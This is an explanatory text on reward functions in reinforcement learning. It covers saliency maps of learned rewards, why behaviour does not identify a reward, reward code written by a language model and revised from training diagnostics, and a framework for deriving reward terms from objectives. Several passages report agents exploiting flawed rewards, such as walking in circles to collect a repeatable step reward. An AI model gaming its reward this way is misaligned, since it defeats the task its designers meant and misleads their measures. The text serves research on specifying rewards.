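### Looking inside a learned reward

A reward function learned by a neural network can't be read term by term. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, made an early attempt to inspect such networks using saliency maps, which show how strongly each part of an image affects the network's output. They then tested their guesses with images they made by hand.

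In one grid, an agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal block, which it then covered. The saliency map suggested that the network's reward output depended only on the picture after the move. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network output 1 whenever no goal was visible in that picture. When they deleted the goal from the picture, the output was close to 1, although the agent had not reached the goal. When they added a second goal, the output was about 0, even though the agent had just reached the first.

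The wrong rule did surprisingly little harm. In a new grid with two goals, the network gave a reward of about 0 when the agent was on a goal and slightly less when it wasn't. Reaching a goal still earned more than staying away, and agents trained on this reward did almost as well as agents trained on the true one. If there had been an object that deleted all the goals, though, the learned reward would have led the agent straight to it.

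Saliency maps for the video game Seaquest showed that the reward network relied mainly on the score display. Hiding the score made the network's rewards much noisier, but an agent trained on them still performed roughly as well as one trained with the score visible. A saliency map can therefore show what a reward depends on, but not whether that dependence will change an agent's behaviour. To find that out, researchers still have to compare trajectories or train an agent in the changed environment. These networks were small and had learned from the true rewards, which is easier than learning from people's judgements.

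### Why behaviour does not reveal the reward

If the reward code is missing, an engineer might try to infer the reward from the controller's behaviour, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. Skalse and Abate (2024) analyse two obstacles to this in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

Many rewards lead to the same behaviour. In the corridor with two exits, an agent that walks straight to the goal worth 5 could have any step reward between −5/6 and 0. More data from the same starting cell won't narrow this range, but data from a different one might. One cell to the left, the goal is nine steps away and the exit only one, so an agent with a step reward below −5/8 leaves by the exit. Seeing the agent do this would narrow the range to between −5/6 and −5/8. Observing an agent in several environments can narrow the range in the same way, but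 an observer who doesn't know what the goal is worth can still learn only the ratio of the step reward to the goal reward.

The other obstacle is that any inference needs an assumption about how the agent turns rewards into actions. Most methods assume that it acts optimally, or nearly optimally with some random mistakes, but a trained controller may do neither. For example, an observer who assumed that Charniak's looping agents acted optimally would wrongly infer a reward for pacing.

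Inferring the reward and the agent's decision rule together doesn't solve the problem. Skalse and Abate cite earlier proofs that, when both are unknown, a preference for simple explanations always allows useless answers. Even perfect inference would only identify rewards under which the behaviour makes sense. The reward the designers used might not be among them, since the agent's training can go wrong.

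### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now write reward functions as code, so an engineer also has to check what behavior that code is meant to reward. Wang and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to write extra rewards for nine grid tasks and four simulated robots. A new agent trained on each reward in a short trial, usually 500 episodes long. A program then checked the logs for signs of trouble, and the model revised its code up to three times before the full training run.

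A common fault was a small reward that the agent could collect repeatedly. In the larger key-and-door grid, one reward function gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward. The agent walked in circles and completed the task about 5% of the time. The program flagged such cases when the average return was above 0.5 and the success rate was below 20%.

| Share of episodes that succeed | No extra reward | One attempt by the model | After revision | Written by people |
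|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key and door, larger grid | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| Key in a corridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| Gap in the lava | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| Four rooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

Revision helped greatly on the first two tasks. On the other two, agents did best with no extra reward, so deleting the model's code would have been better than revising it.

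The diagnosis itself may have contributed little to the improvement. The revision prompts also contained a general list of common faults. When Wang and colleagues removed both the list and the diagnosis, success fell to 68.6% on the key-and-door task and 11.5% in the corridor. Restoring only the list brought it back to 87.6% and 70.7%. They then repeated the comparison with three language models on both tasks, giving each model the list from the start. Revision changed the success rate by −5.6 to +15.7 percentage points, and none of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

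The rule that flags high returns with low success also fails when a task doesn't define success. The simulated runner and hopper had no finish line, so the program recorded a success rate of zero while returns reached about 2,000. It flagged a problem in every round, and the model responded by deleting useful parts of the reward. A replacement rule based on whether returns were rising or falling stopped the false alarms but produced no reliable improvement.

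The hopper mostly needed more training. With its standard reward and 1,600 episodes of training, it averaged a return of 882, compared with 525 for the revised rewards with the same total number of episodes. A small factorial test supports this. Wang and colleagues trained agents on every combination of five reward functions and five random seeds. The choice of reward function accounted for an estimated 96% of the variation in results on the key-and-door task, but only 7% for the hopper, though with just 25 runs the true figure for the hopper could be from 0% to 63%. When the reward explains so little of the variation, an engineer has reason to look at the training before rewriting the reward.

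### Deriving the terms from objectives

If the reward does turn out to be at fault, someone has to write a better one. Most people do this by trial and error. In a survey of 24 experts that Knox describes, 92% had designed their latest reward function that way. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, propose a more systematic procedure:

1. List the objectives of the task and keep asking why each one matters. For a car, "avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" both come down to saving time.
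2. Find something measurable for each basic objective, such as the length of the trip in seconds.
3. Draw a graph of which measurements cause which, and choose the cheapest set that accounts for everything on the list. A standard algorithm for flows in networks can find this set.
4. Fit the weights by asking a person to choose between invented outcomes, such as a faster trip and a cheaper one. Each question is chosen to rule out a large share of the weights that are still possible.

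The number of questions needed for the last step is roughly proportional to the number of terms times the logarithm of the required precision. Because the questions concern complete outcomes, the answers can show how much a person would give up to save time or effort, which designers otherwise tend to guess.

Shi and Knox provide proofs and algorithms but no experiments, so nobody yet knows whether the procedure leads to better-behaved agents. It assumes that the person answers consistently and that the designer knows what causes what. The choice of measurements can also bring back the old problem. One of their examples uses peak acceleration to measure collision avoidance, so a car that brakes hard to avoid hitting someone would lose reward.
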